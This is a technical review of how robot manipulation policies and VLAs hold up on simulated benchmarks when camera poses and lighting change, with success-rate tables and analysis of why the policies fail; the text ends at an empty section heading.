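The code in NVIDIA's *Sim-to-Real Strategy 1*, a tutorial on varying simulated scenes for training, picks a new temperature between 2,500 and 9,500 K at each reset. The standard conversion, with daylight as white and the largest multiplier set to 1, gives roughly these values at the two ends:

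| Colour temperature | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 K (warm) | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 9,500 K (cool) | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Since a pixel's colour is the lamp's colour multiplied by the surface's, the two can be impossible to separate. A white cube under the warm lamp produces the same pixels as an orange cube with reflectances of 1.00, 0.37 and 0.07 under a white lamp. A blue block with reflectances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80 reflects 0.05, 0.04 and 0.05 under the warm lamp, which is close to black. A policy could correct for the tint if the picture includes an object of known colour, such as the robot's own arm.

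Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the task. In *RoboLab*, 26 of the 120 tasks require recognising colours, but Yang and colleagues ran their lighting tests on two others, putting a banana in a bowl and putting both a banana and a cube in a bowl. These objects can be told apart by shape, so the results are weak evidence of how well a policy would sort red blocks from orange ones under a warm lamp.

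Colour temperature can also cause glare. With the multipliers above, the warm lamp gives only about half as much visible brightness as a white one. A renderer can compensate by scaling up all three multipliers until the brightness matches, but this raises the red multiplier to 2.06, so any white surface that was above half of full scale clips in the red channel. A colour test is therefore partly a test of overexposure if the renderer compensates, or of dimming if it does not.

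Making the lamp warmer changes the shadows if the ambient light stays white. With A = 0.2 and D = 0.6, the contrast at 2,500 K remains 0.60 in the red channel but falls to 0.36 in green and 0.09 in blue. The shadow looks bluish and is almost invisible in the blue channel. If the ambient light has the same colour temperature as the lamp, the contrast stays at 0.60 in all three channels.

### Relighting the scene or dimming the picture

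Some "lighting" tests alter the camera image and leave the lamps unchanged. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested policies for tasks such as inserting a tube or a USB plug. Their "Light" condition multiplies the camera's red, green and blue values by 0.5 before the policy receives them. They used the same operation in simulation and on a real robot, where its practical advantage over a dimmer switch is that software can halve the values exactly.

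The box and table, at 1.0 and 1.2, both clip to 255, so the edge between them disappears. Halving the lamp intensity restores the edge by giving values of 128 and 153, whereas halving the pixel values turns both surfaces into 128. Pixel scaling also doesn't move shadows or highlights, and a factor below 1 cannot create new glare. It therefore tests whether a policy tolerates a darker input, but not whether it works in a differently lit room.

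If the image uses the sRGB curve, halving the stored value of a white surface corresponds to cutting the light to about 21%. A factor of 0.5 therefore imitates a lamp at roughly a fifth of its strength, though it is easy to misread as half. *LIBERO-Plus* tests lamp changes and image effects separately, under "light conditions" and "sensor noise". The image effects include artificial fog, which brightens the picture and lowers its contrast.

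### What the suites vary

The main suites control different parts of this calculation.

| Suite | Lighting controls | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Factor World, Xie and colleagues | ambient and diffuse light | 0.2 to 0.8 for each |
| *THE COLOSSEUM*, Pumacay and colleagues | colour of three directional lamps | 0 to 0.5 in red, green and blue |
| *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei and colleagues | diffuse colour, lamp direction, specular strength, shadows | shadows on or off; no numbers for the rest |
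| *RoboLab*, Yang and colleagues | colour temperature, directional shadows, dim and overexposed scenes | 500-fold change in intensity; no kelvin range |
| MetaFine, Xu and colleagues | ambient intensity, along with lamp direction and colour temperature | ambient ±0.10, ±0.25 or ±0.40 around a nominal 1 |

Factor World's range includes both shadows calculated above. If its ambient and diffuse values vary independently and a single overhead lamp lights the table, the contrast ranges from 0.11 to 0.67, and is below 0.20 in about one setting in nine. A perfectly white surface would clip in half of the settings, but one that reflects 70% of the light would clip in about 4%. The suite therefore tests shadows of many strengths but rarely overexposes anything except very pale objects.

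*THE COLOSSEUM* gives all three lamps the same random colour. The range includes pure green light and no lamp light, and no colour temperature can produce either. Each random draw changes both colour and brightness, so it is unclear which one caused a failure.

*LIBERO-Plus* has 1,142 lighting tasks, which Fei and colleagues balanced across the four controls. Its lighting score, like its camera score, averages over very different problems. Switching off shadows removes a cue to height, while stronger specular light can hide part of an object. One of their examples of a diffuse colour is pure red. If that were the only light, no policy could use colour to tell a red mug from a white mug that reflects the same amount of red.

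The sizes of the changes are just as hard to compare. MetaFine's severe level changes the ambient light by 0.40, which alters a lit surface's brightness by only 20% if the lamp and the ambient light start out equally strong. The shadow contrast then goes from 0.33 to 0.26 if the ambient light gets brighter, or to 0.45 if it gets dimmer. *RoboLab*'s 500-fold range is about nine doublings. A surface just below clipping at the bright end would fall to pixel level 1 at the dim end, or to level 7 with the sRGB curve. Renderers can also compress bright tones before they store an image, so the pixels may change far less than the lamps do.

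Measuring the image would put these tests on a common scale. A simulator could count how many of the target's pixels have reached 255, using the mask that checks whether the target is in view, and compare the brightness on either side of a shadow's edge.

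## How much does success fall when the camera moves?

Published results range from a loss of a few percentage points to almost total failure. The size of the drop depends mostly on which camera moved, how far it moved, and whether the policy had a second camera whose view stayed the same.

### Factor World in 2023

The first careful measurements used small networks and small camera movements. Xie and colleagues studied three of Factor World's 19 tasks: moving a block to a goal, moving a block between bins, and opening a door. Scripts with access to the exact object positions produced 1,000 or 2,000 demonstrations per task. The policies learned from 84 × 84 pixel images, the gripper's position, and the distance between its fingers.

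The demonstrations came from 5 to 100 training environments, each with its own random camera position, lighting and textures. Xie and colleagues tested each property on 100 new values and averaged the results over five training runs per task. Camera position was among the hardest properties, along with object and table textures. The largest generalization gap fell from about 40 percentage points with 5 training environments to below 10 points with 100.

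The gap also roughly doubled as the camera's range grew from 2.5 to 7.5 cm on each axis. Xie and colleagues widened the range in both training and testing, so this result shows how much harder a wide range is to learn from a fixed number of examples. It does not show how quickly a policy trained at a single camera pose fails as the camera moves away from that pose.

Their real robot was closer to that case because its training data had only one head orientation. Its policy picked up objects in 91.7% of attempts with the head in its usual orientation and in 45.8% with the head in new orientations.

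### How LIBERO-Plus chose its camera tasks

*LIBERO-Plus* made the same kind of measurement possible for large VLAs. LIBERO has 40 tasks in four suites, which emphasise spatial layout, object type, goals and long sequences of steps. Fei and colleagues generated 500 altered tasks for each of seven kinds of change in each suite. Of these 14,000 candidates, 2,000 had a moved scene camera. They then discarded the tasks that most policies solved and balanced the sub-types, which left 10,030 tasks, including 1,599 for the camera.

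Discarding easy tasks makes a benchmark harder, but the effect on the camera tasks was small. The ten policies that Fei and colleagues tested scored 0.2 to 6.4 points lower on the final camera tasks than on the candidate tasks. Nearly all of the drop from an ordinary LIBERO score therefore comes from moving the camera rather than from discarding easy tasks.

Fei and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how many of four VLAs (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA) solved each task, from all four at level 1 to none at level 5, rather than by how many centimetres or degrees the camera moved. The scores of those four policies are therefore certain to fall from level 1 to level 5.

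Few camera tasks fall in the easy levels. UniVLA solved only 1.8% of the final camera tasks, or about 29, so level 1 can contain no more than that. A level 2 task needs three successes, so at least one of UniVLA and π0, which solved 13.8%, must have solved it. Levels 1 and 2 together can therefore contain at most 16% of the camera tasks.

In most later papers, the policy trains only on standard LIBERO demonstrations and attempts each altered task once. *DIVA* (2026), a paper on making VLAs ignore irrelevant parts of the image, calls this the official zero-shot protocol. With 1,599 attempts, a camera score near 50% is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way.

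### The scores from 2025

Fei and colleagues report the following success rates. The middle column covers the camera candidates, and the last column covers the 1,599 tasks that remained.

| Policy | Camera unmoved | Camera moved, candidates | Camera moved, final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 56.4% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% | 55.2% |
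| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| NORA | 87.9% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Ordinary LIBERO scores poorly predict success after the camera moves. UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT differ by 2 points with the camera in place and by 55 points once it moves. π0-FAST has a lower ordinary score than either, but it keeps the largest share of its successes when the camera moves, at 78%.

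π0 and π0-FAST are closely related. π0 generates a continuous movement, while π0-FAST compresses the movement into a short string of symbols and predicts those one after another. Fei and colleagues credit the varied training data of both models for their robustness. That can't explain the camera results, where one of them loses 19 points and the other 78. The table does not reveal whether the action format, the fine-tuning or something else made the difference.

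### What the wrist camera contributes

Comparing the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT best isolates a cause. The one without a wrist camera scores less than 2 points lower when the scene camera stays in place, but 43 points lower when the scene camera moves. The versions also differ in training, because the standard one uses a separate network for each suite. Fei and colleagues tested a third version, with a wrist camera and a single network trained on all four suites, and it scored 57.9% on the camera candidates. The wrist camera therefore probably explains most of the 43-point gap.

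The wrist image helps because it doesn't change when the scene camera moves. When Fei and colleagues replaced the scene image with a black frame and kept the wrist image, three policies still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of their tasks. A score of 50% or 60% with a moved scene camera is therefore weak evidence that a policy can use the new view, since the wrist image alone may account for nearly all of that score.

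This is why Huang and colleagues mask the wrist image in their tests. Their π0.5, fine-tuned on standard LIBERO, completed 91.1% of ordinary tasks but only 16.8% of the *LIBERO-Plus* camera tasks. They also split the result by type of movement:

| Camera movement | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Further from the scene | 313 | 1.1% |
| Around the scene on a sphere | 992 | 13.2% |
| Turned in place by 2° to 10° | 294 | 45.7% |

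Tasks in which the camera turns in place make up less than a fifth of the total but account for about half of the successes. Even these small turns caused more than half of the rollouts to fail. Moving the camera back reduced success the most, although it keeps the same side of every object in view and the same point at the centre of the picture. It makes everything look smaller, and a policy that has only seen a bowl at one size may not handle that.

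### Newer policies

By late 2026, developers had raised the total *LIBERO-Plus* score far more than the camera score. Several of the strongest new entries are world action models, policies built around a network that predicts how the scene will change. *ZimaBlue* (2026) describes one that learned from large amounts of video. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) adds similar prediction to a VLA, while *Leap-VLA* (2026) enables a slow vision-language network to control a robot at a high rate. *RoboSeed* (2026), a broad evaluation of robot policies, includes results for the VLA ABot-M0. These four policies and the two older ones included here for comparison were all trained without *LIBERO-Plus* data.

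| Policy | Camera tasks | All seven kinds of change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 56.4% | 69.6% |
| π0-FAST (2025) | 65.1% | 61.6% |
| *PLaW-VLA* | 41.5% | 72.7% |
| *ZimaBlue* | 58.1% | 86.7% |
| ABot-M0, in *RoboSeed* | 65.7% | 80.0% |
| *Leap-VLA* | 77.2% | 69.2% |

ZimaBlue's total is 17 points above OpenVLA-OFT's, but its camera score is less than 2 points higher. Leap-VLA has the best camera score in the table and one of the lower totals. Similarly, *ΔWAM* (2026), another world action model, has the highest total in its own comparison, at 87.8%, but its camera score of 60.9% is 14.9 points below the best competitor's.

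A high total score can hide camera failures because camera tasks make up only 16% of the benchmark. A policy that failed all of them could still score 84%. If every task counts equally, camera failures account for almost 7 of the 13 points by which ZimaBlue falls short of a perfect score.

Some designs have made larger gains when the camera moves. *StellaVLA* (2026) gives its policy a structured example of the task to follow and scores 85.1% overall. Its largest improvement over a comparable policy, StarVLA-OFT, was 23.5 points on moved cameras. The example may help there because the procedure it shows remains valid when the view changes.

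*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), an independent comparison, found a similar typical success rate. It ran six open policies on *LIBERO-Plus*, and they averaged 58.3% on camera tasks, the lowest of the six kinds of change it averaged. The weakest policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, scored 40.2%.

The newer results also show that many of the hardest tasks are possible. Leap-VLA completed 53.3% of the level 5 tasks across all seven kinds of change, although the four grading policies had solved none of them. ZimaBlue reached 95.4% on the camera tasks after further training on *LIBERO-Plus* data, so at most about one camera task in twenty can be impossible, and other policies' low scores are mostly due to the policies themselves.

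### Policies trained only on real robots

In all these simulated tests, the policy was trained in the same simulator used to test it. In *RoboLab*, Yang and colleagues removed that advantage by testing policies with no simulated training. The policies had been fine-tuned on DROID, a large collection of demonstrations from real robots. The researchers copied the DROID robot's arm, gripper and two cameras in simulation, placed the simulated cameras to match the real ones, and used an office-like background.

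For the camera test, they used the same two simple tasks as for lighting and randomised the position and orientation of the cameras.

| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera moved | 85% | 45% | 50% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60% | 25% | 10% |

As with lighting, the table has no row for the same tasks with nothing changed, so the size of each drop is unknown. For π0.5, a rough substitute is its 95% success rate when the objects started up to 10 cm from their usual places and the cameras stayed put. Its success rate was about 10 points lower than that with the scene camera moved and about 35 points lower with the wrist camera moved. The same comparison doesn't work for π0, which succeeded in only 22.5% of rollouts with displaced objects, less than half its success rate with the scene camera moved.

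The samples are also small. Each policy had 20 rollouts per camera change, ten on each of two tasks. The 95% Wilson interval for π0.5 runs from 64% to 95% with the scene camera moved, which overlaps with the 39% to 78% interval for the wrist camera. But all three policies did worse with the wrist camera moved. Together they succeeded in 19 of 60 rollouts, compared with 36 of 60 for the scene camera, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

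### When the wrist camera itself moves

Unlike *RoboLab*, *WARP-VLA* has a baseline and known camera distances, and it runs many more rollouts. It shifts the wrist camera on its mount by 2, 4 or 6 cm in seven directions. Half of the 14 settings at each distance also tilt the camera, by 3° at 2 cm, 6° at 4 cm and 9° at 6 cm. The scene camera does not move. Each policy attempts all 40 LIBERO tasks once in each setting, which makes 560 rollouts per distance.

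Two of the four policies below, GAM (*Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning*, 2026) and Spatial Forcing, use extra information about three-dimensional shape. The other two are π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7.

| Policy | Unmoved | 2 cm | 4 cm | 6 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | 98.4% | 87.5% | 55.0% | 33.4% |
| Spatial Forcing | 97.7% | 88.6% | 43.1% | 21.1% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 86.1% | 26.1% | 11.8% |
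| π0.5 | 95.2% | 90.5% | 20.9% | 6.1% |

When the camera moves 2 cm, all four policies look fairly robust and are within 5 points of one another. At 4 cm they are 34 points apart, and π0.5, which had been the best, is the worst. A test that stopped at 2 cm would have ranked them wrongly for any larger shift. Geometric knowledge helps, but GAM still loses two thirds of its successes at 6 cm.

The sharp drop in success between camera shifts of 2 and 4 cm fits the geometry of grasping. A policy that steers by a remembered pixel position misses by as much as the camera moved, and LIBERO's simulated gripper opens to about 8 cm. If the miss is along the direction in which the fingers close, an object 4 cm wide just fits between them after a 2 cm shift, but after a 4 cm shift a fingertip comes down on the middle of the object.

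Success also falls on real robots when the camera moves. In *WARP-VLA*'s tests with 3D-printed camera mounts, π0.5 succeeded in 78% of attempts with the usual mount and averaged 36.7% across nine mounts that shifted or tilted the camera.

Policies rely on the wrist camera for the last part of the reach, which explains both these results and the seemingly contradictory finding that a wrist camera makes policies more robust. When the scene camera moves, the wrist image is still correct and can guide the end of the reach. Moving the wrist camera makes that image misleading, and the policy doesn't switch to the intact scene image.

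The scene image alone would often have been enough to complete the task. Huang and colleagues' π0.5 completed 91.1% of ordinary LIBERO tasks when trained and run with only the scene camera. The π0.5 trained with both cameras fell to 6.1% when its wrist camera moved by 6 cm, although its scene view was unchanged. Training with two cameras evidently did not teach it to complete tasks with only one reliable view.

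*LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of changes to the robot's hardware set-up, appears to point the other way. It pools eight policies at its third level of severity:

| Change | Success |
|---|---|
| Scene camera position | 44.8% |
| Scene camera orientation | 59.6% |
| Scene camera field of view | 77.7% |
| Wrist camera mount | 89.0% |

Here, moving the wrist camera seems to reduce success less than moving the other camera. But the same level can mean very different distances for different cameras, and 89% is close to what *WARP-VLA* found for a 2 cm shift. The two studies would agree if *LIBERO-RIG*'s mount changes are about 2 cm. Neither ranking shows which camera matters more in general, because each depends on how far the testers moved each camera.

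Training data matters too. DROID's demonstrations come from many places, with the scene camera in many different positions but the wrist camera on a standard mount. Policies trained on DROID have therefore seen varied scene views but not varied wrist views. That could explain why π0.5 coped well with a moved scene camera in *RoboLab*, while the version that Huang and colleagues trained on one fixed LIBERO view did not. The wrist image also helped, because *RoboLab* left it on.

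### Why the policies fail

One explanation is that policies memorise where things appear in the image. Fei and colleagues' experiment with displaced objects suggested this, but could not rule out that the policies were replaying memorised movements. *WARP-VLA*'s real-robot trials help to distinguish the two. When the camera mount was altered, π0.5 still approached the right object but did not centre it between the fingers. A replayed movement would not depend on the camera, so it would have ended in the usual place. The misplaced grasps suggest that the policy was lining the object up with a remembered position in the wrist image.

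Policies may also rely on parts of the image that are irrelevant to the task. In *Beyond Viewpoint Generalization*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared policies trained from one camera position with policies also trained on views from 20° to either side. They tested both kinds from the original position and traced which parts of the image most affected the output. The single-view policies responded more to the background, and the multi-view policies more to the gripper and the objects. Relying on the background is risky when the camera moves, because an orbit can put a different wall behind the table in the image.

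Liang and colleagues also tried to read the positions of the gripper and objects from each network's internal features. A linear formula worked better on the single-view networks, and a more flexible, nonlinear decoder worked better on the multi-view ones. They interpret this as a richer representation replacing a simple shortcut, but the evidence is shaky. On one task, the flexible decoder recovered the gripper's position from the single-view features with an R² (the share of variation explained) of only 0.28, against 0.93 for the linear formula. A flexible decoder can normally represent a linear formula too, so the gap suggests that this decoder was poorly fitted.

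A third possible cause is proprioception. A policy that receives the robot's joint angles as input has less need to find the gripper in the image, so it may never learn to compare the gripper's position with the object's visually. That comparison would help the policy keep working when the camera moves.

In *VIEWPACT*, Tu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used LIBERO to measure this dependence by masking the robot-state inputs of trained policies during testing. For the three smaller policies, they set the joint readings and gripper position to zero. These policies were ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions, and two versions of Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones.

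| Policy | With robot state | State masked |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 64.6% | 19.3% |
| Diffusion Policy (UNet) | 65.1% | 1.6% |
| Diffusion Policy (transformer) | 52.7% | 0.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 96.5% |

The three smaller policies depend on the readings, but the collapse overstates how much they need them. A row of zeros represents an actual arm pose, which may never have appeared in training, and it could disrupt the network as badly as a moved camera does. Tu and colleagues similarly note that masking shows which inputs a trained policy relies on, but not which ones it could do without. When they retrained the policies on images alone, they recovered most of the lost success.

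The masking test also left the cameras in place, so it does not measure how much proprioception contributes to failures when the camera moves. Tu and colleagues ran a separate camera test in another simulator. An ACT policy trained with one fixed scene view and a wrist camera averaged 37.4% success from unseen viewpoints over five tasks. Task averages ranged from 11% for moving a playing card to 63% for putting an object in a cabinet, and the policy never succeeded from the worst viewpoint.

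π0.5 is the difficult case for this explanation. It lost almost nothing when Tu and colleagues masked its robot-state inputs, yet other versions of it fell to 16.8% with a moved scene camera and to 6.1% with a moved wrist camera. Dependence on proprioception may contribute to the failures of small policies such as ACT, but a policy can be free of it and still be tied to one camera pose. For π0.5, a memorised link between the picture and the movement fits the evidence better.

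## Do lighting changes make policies fail, and why do studies disagree?

Lighting changes make some policies fail almost completely and hardly affect others, and studies disagree about how much lighting matters. In 2023, Xie and colleagues found lighting to be one of the easier changes for policies to handle in Factor World. In 2024, Pumacay and colleagues listed it among the three most damaging changes in their suite, along with extra objects and a new colour for the target object. Fei and colleagues describe policies as relatively resilient to lighting changes, although one of the ten they tested lost nearly all its successes, and Yang and colleagues call their policies robust to such changes.

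Part of this disagreement comes from how lighting ranks against other changes. PerAct, a policy tested in *THE COLOSSEUM*, and the π0 policy tested in *LIBERO-Plus* each lost about 16% of their successes when the lighting changed. Lighting looks mild in *LIBERO-Plus* because π0 lost 83% of its successes when the camera moved, but it looks serious in *THE COLOSSEUM* partly because moving the cameras did not hurt PerAct's performance.

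### The ranking in *THE COLOSSEUM*

Pumacay and colleagues took 20 tasks from RLBench, an older collection of simulated robot tasks, and applied 14 kinds of change to them. The tasks vary in length from opening a drawer, which needs fewer than 100 steps, to emptying a dishwasher, which can take more than 1,000. Eight of the changes affect the objects: the colour, texture and size of both the object the robot handles and the one that receives it, plus friction and mass. The other six are lamp colour, table colour, table texture, background texture, extra objects and camera pose. Some changes don't suit every task, so the suite has 235 test sets of 25 episodes each. The team trained each learned policy only once.

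They tested five methods. R3M-MLP and MVP-MLP are 2D policies, in which a small trained network turns the output of a frozen image encoder into actions. PerAct and RVT are 3D policies, which also receive depth images that record the distance to each surface. PerAct turns these images into a grid of small coloured cubes, and RVT turns them into a cloud of coloured points that it renders from new angles. VoxPoser needs no training on the tasks and uses a language model to write code that marks where the arm should go.

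We can learn little about lighting from the 2D policies' results, because these policies rarely succeeded under any conditions. MVP-MLP averaged 3.4% with the default lamps and 1.6% with new ones. Most of that drop comes from one task, closing a box, where its successes fell from 10 in 25 to 2 in 25. R3M-MLP did best on the same task but has no score for it with new lamps. VoxPoser succeeded at only two tasks. With new lamps, its score rose on one and fell on the other, and chance could explain both changes.

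That leaves the 3D policies. Seven kinds of change apply to all 20 tasks, and averaging the published results for each task gives these success rates:

| Change | PerAct | RVT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 43.6% |
| Extra objects | 27.1% | 18.8% |
| Colour of the handled object | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Table colour | 30.4% | 30.0% |
| Lamp colour | 29.1% | 34.0% |
| Table texture | 23.2% | 45.2% |
| Background texture | 33.5% | 46.4% |
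| Camera pose | 36.3% | 42.2% |

Lighting was a middling problem, fourth of the seven, for PerAct and RVT, the only learned policies that worked. The number of rollouts alone makes each lighting drop uncertain by about 4 points either way, so RVT's 10-point drop is fairly clear, but PerAct's 5-point drop is barely distinguishable from zero.

RVT's results also changed greatly on individual tasks, which its average doesn't show. Under new lamps, its success rate fell from 80% to zero at moving a hanger and from 84% to 32% at throwing a ball through a hoop, but rose from zero to 40% at stacking cups. It's unlikely that the new lamps helped with stacking cups, because success at that task also rose after five of the other six changes in the table. The unaltered test set for that task was probably unusual in some way.

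A simulator calculates depth from the shapes in the scene, so lighting can't change it. RVT and PerAct therefore still received correct information about where everything was, and the harm must have come through the colours. The suite's random lamp colours can make one object look like another or turn it nearly black.

### From 6 points to 72 in *LIBERO-Plus*

Fei and colleagues tested lighting on far more rollouts. Each of their ten policies attempted 2,000 candidate tasks with altered lamps, so each score is uncertain by at most about 2 points.

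| Policy | Default light | Altered light | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one network for all suites | 97.6% | 91.6% | 6.0 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 87.9% | 9.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 11.3 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 73.0% | 12.5 |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.6% | 14.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 68.2% | 27.1 |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 59.1% | 36.1 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 29.4% | 49.7 |
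| NORA | 87.9% | 31.0% | 56.9 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.4% | 72.1 |

The policies lost about 30 points on average, but hardly any of them had a loss close to that. All ten were tested under the same kinds of lighting in the same simulator, so the differences in their losses must come from the policies themselves.

Discarding the tasks that most policies had solved should have lowered scores on the final benchmark, as it did for moved cameras. But for lighting, all ten scores rose, and the average went from 61% to 67%. The discarded lighting tasks must therefore have been harder, on the whole, than the ones that stayed.

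The most likely reason is that Fei and colleagues also balanced the benchmark across its four types of lighting change. If one type was both harder and more common among the candidates, balancing would have removed many of its tasks. The main results give each policy only one lighting score, so they don't show which type is hardest. But they suggest that the types differ a lot in difficulty and that the overall score depends on the mix of types.

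### Does the wrist camera explain the resilience?

Fei and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to the wrist camera. They argue that its close-up view stays relatively stable when the lamps change and still shows the shapes and contacts the robot needs.

The comparison of OpenVLA-OFT versions suggests that a wrist camera provides a limited benefit. The version without one lost 27 points. With a wrist camera, the loss was 11 points for networks trained separately on each task suite and 6 points for a single network trained on all four. The wrist camera therefore seems to reduce the loss by roughly 16 to 21 points.

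The blackout test adds weaker support. Three policies still completed 43% to 67% of their tasks with only the scene image blacked out. But policies whose success rates drop only modestly under altered lamps still complete 80% to 90% of their tasks, well above the blackout scores, so they probably still get useful information from the relit scene image.

Neither result shows that the wrist camera's image is stable under new lamps, because the lamps light that view too. The gripper can cast a shadow on the object it is about to grasp, and highlights slide across a shiny surface as the wrist camera moves. Researchers could test the explanation in a simulator by rendering one camera's image under the new lamps and the other's under the old ones. If relighting only the wrist image barely reduced the policy's performance, that would support the explanation.

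The wrist camera also can't explain the largest difference in the table, which is between OpenVLA and the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera. Both use a single scene camera, and this version of OpenVLA-OFT started from OpenVLA's pretrained network. Under altered lighting, OpenVLA scored 4% and this version of OpenVLA-OFT scored 68%. This 64-point gap is at least three times as large as the wrist camera's apparent benefit.

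The cause must be something about the fine-tuning or the way the policy produces actions. OpenVLA predicts each movement as a series of symbols, while OpenVLA-OFT outputs numbers directly and predicts several movements at once. The symbols alone are probably not the cause, since π0-FAST also uses them and lost only 12.5 points.

### Four kinds of light in *RoboLab*

Yang and colleagues write that their models were robust to lighting, with success rates of 90% to 100% across shadows, shifts in colour temperature and a 500-fold range of intensity. Their own results support that statement for only one of the three policies:

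| Lighting | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Strong shadows | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Dim | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Overexposed | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The percentages suggest very small samples. The colour scores are consistent with 30 rollouts each, because 29 successes out of 30 give 96.7% and 2 give 6.7%. All the other scores are multiples of 10%, which suggests 10 rollouts each. With 10 rollouts, π0-FAST's 70% in dim light is compatible with any true success rate from 40% to 89%.

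The missing default-lighting row matters most for π0. Its results under other changes to the same two tasks are a rough substitute. π0 succeeded in 25% of rollouts with new backgrounds and 22.5% with new table textures. A policy with a true success rate of 22.5% would fail ten times in a row about 8% of the time, so ten failures in one lighting condition are weak evidence of harm. It would do so in two separate conditions less than 1% of the time, so strong shadows or overexposure probably did some harm.

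Under the same assumption, π0's 70% in dim light would have a probability of about 0.2%. Dim light may have helped this policy, perhaps because the dim images resembled some of its training images. Or the conditions may have used different mixtures of tasks. Two tasks with the usual ten episodes each would have produced 20 rollouts, so some rows may cover only the easier task. Either way, π0's scores don't support calling it robust.

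### The same models with opposite results

Xu and colleagues tested lighting at three levels of severity in MetaFine. The table below shows success rates averaged across grasping a named part, flipping a switch and pressing a part. For comparison, the last column shows the average under their most severe camera change.

| Policy | Default | Mild lighting | Moderate lighting | Severe lighting | Severe camera move |
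|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 76% | 62% | 39% | 14% | 41% |
| π0 | 74% | 64% | 44% | 15% | 40% |
| DP3 | 74% | 74% | 74% | 73% | 19% |
| ACT | 58% | 43% | 27% | 10% | 21% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 49% | 39% | 16% | 7% | 15% |
| OpenVLA | 44% | 36% | 14% | 8% | 9% |
| Octo | 43% | 29% | 17% | 6% | 8% |

Here severe lighting changes hurt most policies more than severe camera movement did, the reverse of the pattern in *LIBERO-Plus*. The exception was DP3 (3D Diffusion Policy), which new lamps hardly affected. Its input is a point cloud that records shape without relying on colour, so this result confirms that lighting harms the other policies through their images. Because DP3 never used those images, its result doesn't prove that they still showed enough detail for the task.

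*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) found no such collapse. Its suite has 80 tasks for a two-armed robot in four furnished rooms. For the lighting test, the researchers multiplied the light's colour values by a random factor, by default between 0.4 and 1.8, and switched directional light and shadows on or off. They combined the lighting results with those for blur and small shifts of the whole image. On 12 tasks of medium difficulty, success rose from 65% to 69% for π0.5, from 50% to 53% for π0 and from 41% to 44% for X-VLA, another recent VLA.

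The small gains could easily be due to chance, because π0.5's baseline, measured on 12 tasks with 40 episodes each, is uncertain by about 4 points either way. Li and colleagues also report π0.5's results for each type of change, and lighting alone did not lower its success rate. For the other two policies, lighting could have caused a modest loss that doesn't show in the group average, but a collapse like the one in MetaFine would have lowered that average.

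Taken together, the suites give π0 and π0.5 almost every possible result:

| Test | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues, all lighting tasks | 94% → 80% | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues, four kinds of light | 0% to 70%, no baseline | 90% to 100%, no baseline |
| Xu and colleagues, severe lighting | 74% → 15% | 76% → 14% |
| Li and colleagues, lighting, blur and image shifts | 50% → 53% | 65% → 69% |

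### Which explanations fit

The size of the lighting change matters within a suite. In MetaFine, π0.5's success rate fell from 62% to 14% as severity increased. But the published ranges don't explain the differences between suites. Xu and colleagues changed ambient light by at most 40%, while Yang and colleagues varied intensity over a 500-fold range and π0.5 still succeeded nearly every time. MetaFine also changes the lamp's direction and colour temperature, which may have caused most of the drop there, but its parameter table doesn't give the size of either change.

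Small samples could explain some of the odd scores in *RoboLab*, but not the range in *LIBERO-Plus*, where policies scored from 4% to 92% under altered light with 2,000 rollouts each. The renderer can't explain that range either, because every policy used the same one, but it could still contribute to differences between suites. To test that, a team would have to run one policy under matching lamps in two renderers, and none of these teams did.

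Pretraining on large amounts of data seems to offer little protection against lighting changes. In MetaFine, ACT started without a pretrained image encoder, while π0.5 had learned from large collections of images, text and robot data. Under severe lighting, ACT kept 17% of its successes and π0.5 kept 18%. The 64-point gap between OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT is further evidence, since both had the same pretraining.

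The variety of images in the final stage of training fits more of the evidence. In Factor World, the lighting already varied across the training environments, so the test lamps were new examples of a familiar kind of variation. The π0.5 in *RoboLab* was trained on real demonstrations recorded in many places. In *RoboPRO*, Li and colleagues trained each policy on 16,000 demonstrations covering four rooms, several layouts and many levels of clutter. Xu and colleagues describe fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations per task, although their appendix refers to larger sets. Training on only one narrow set of images does little to teach a policy to ignore their exact colours and brightness.

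This explanation also doesn't account for every result. In *RoboLab*, π0 learned from the same real demonstrations as π0.5 and did far worse. In *LIBERO-Plus*, training one OpenVLA-OFT network on all four suites reduced the drop under new lighting from 11 points to 6, which fits the explanation, but increased the drop under new backgrounds from 5 points to 14. To test the explanation directly, researchers could fine-tune the same policy on narrow and varied image sets of equal size, then run both versions under the same new lighting.

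### Glare and faint shadows on their own

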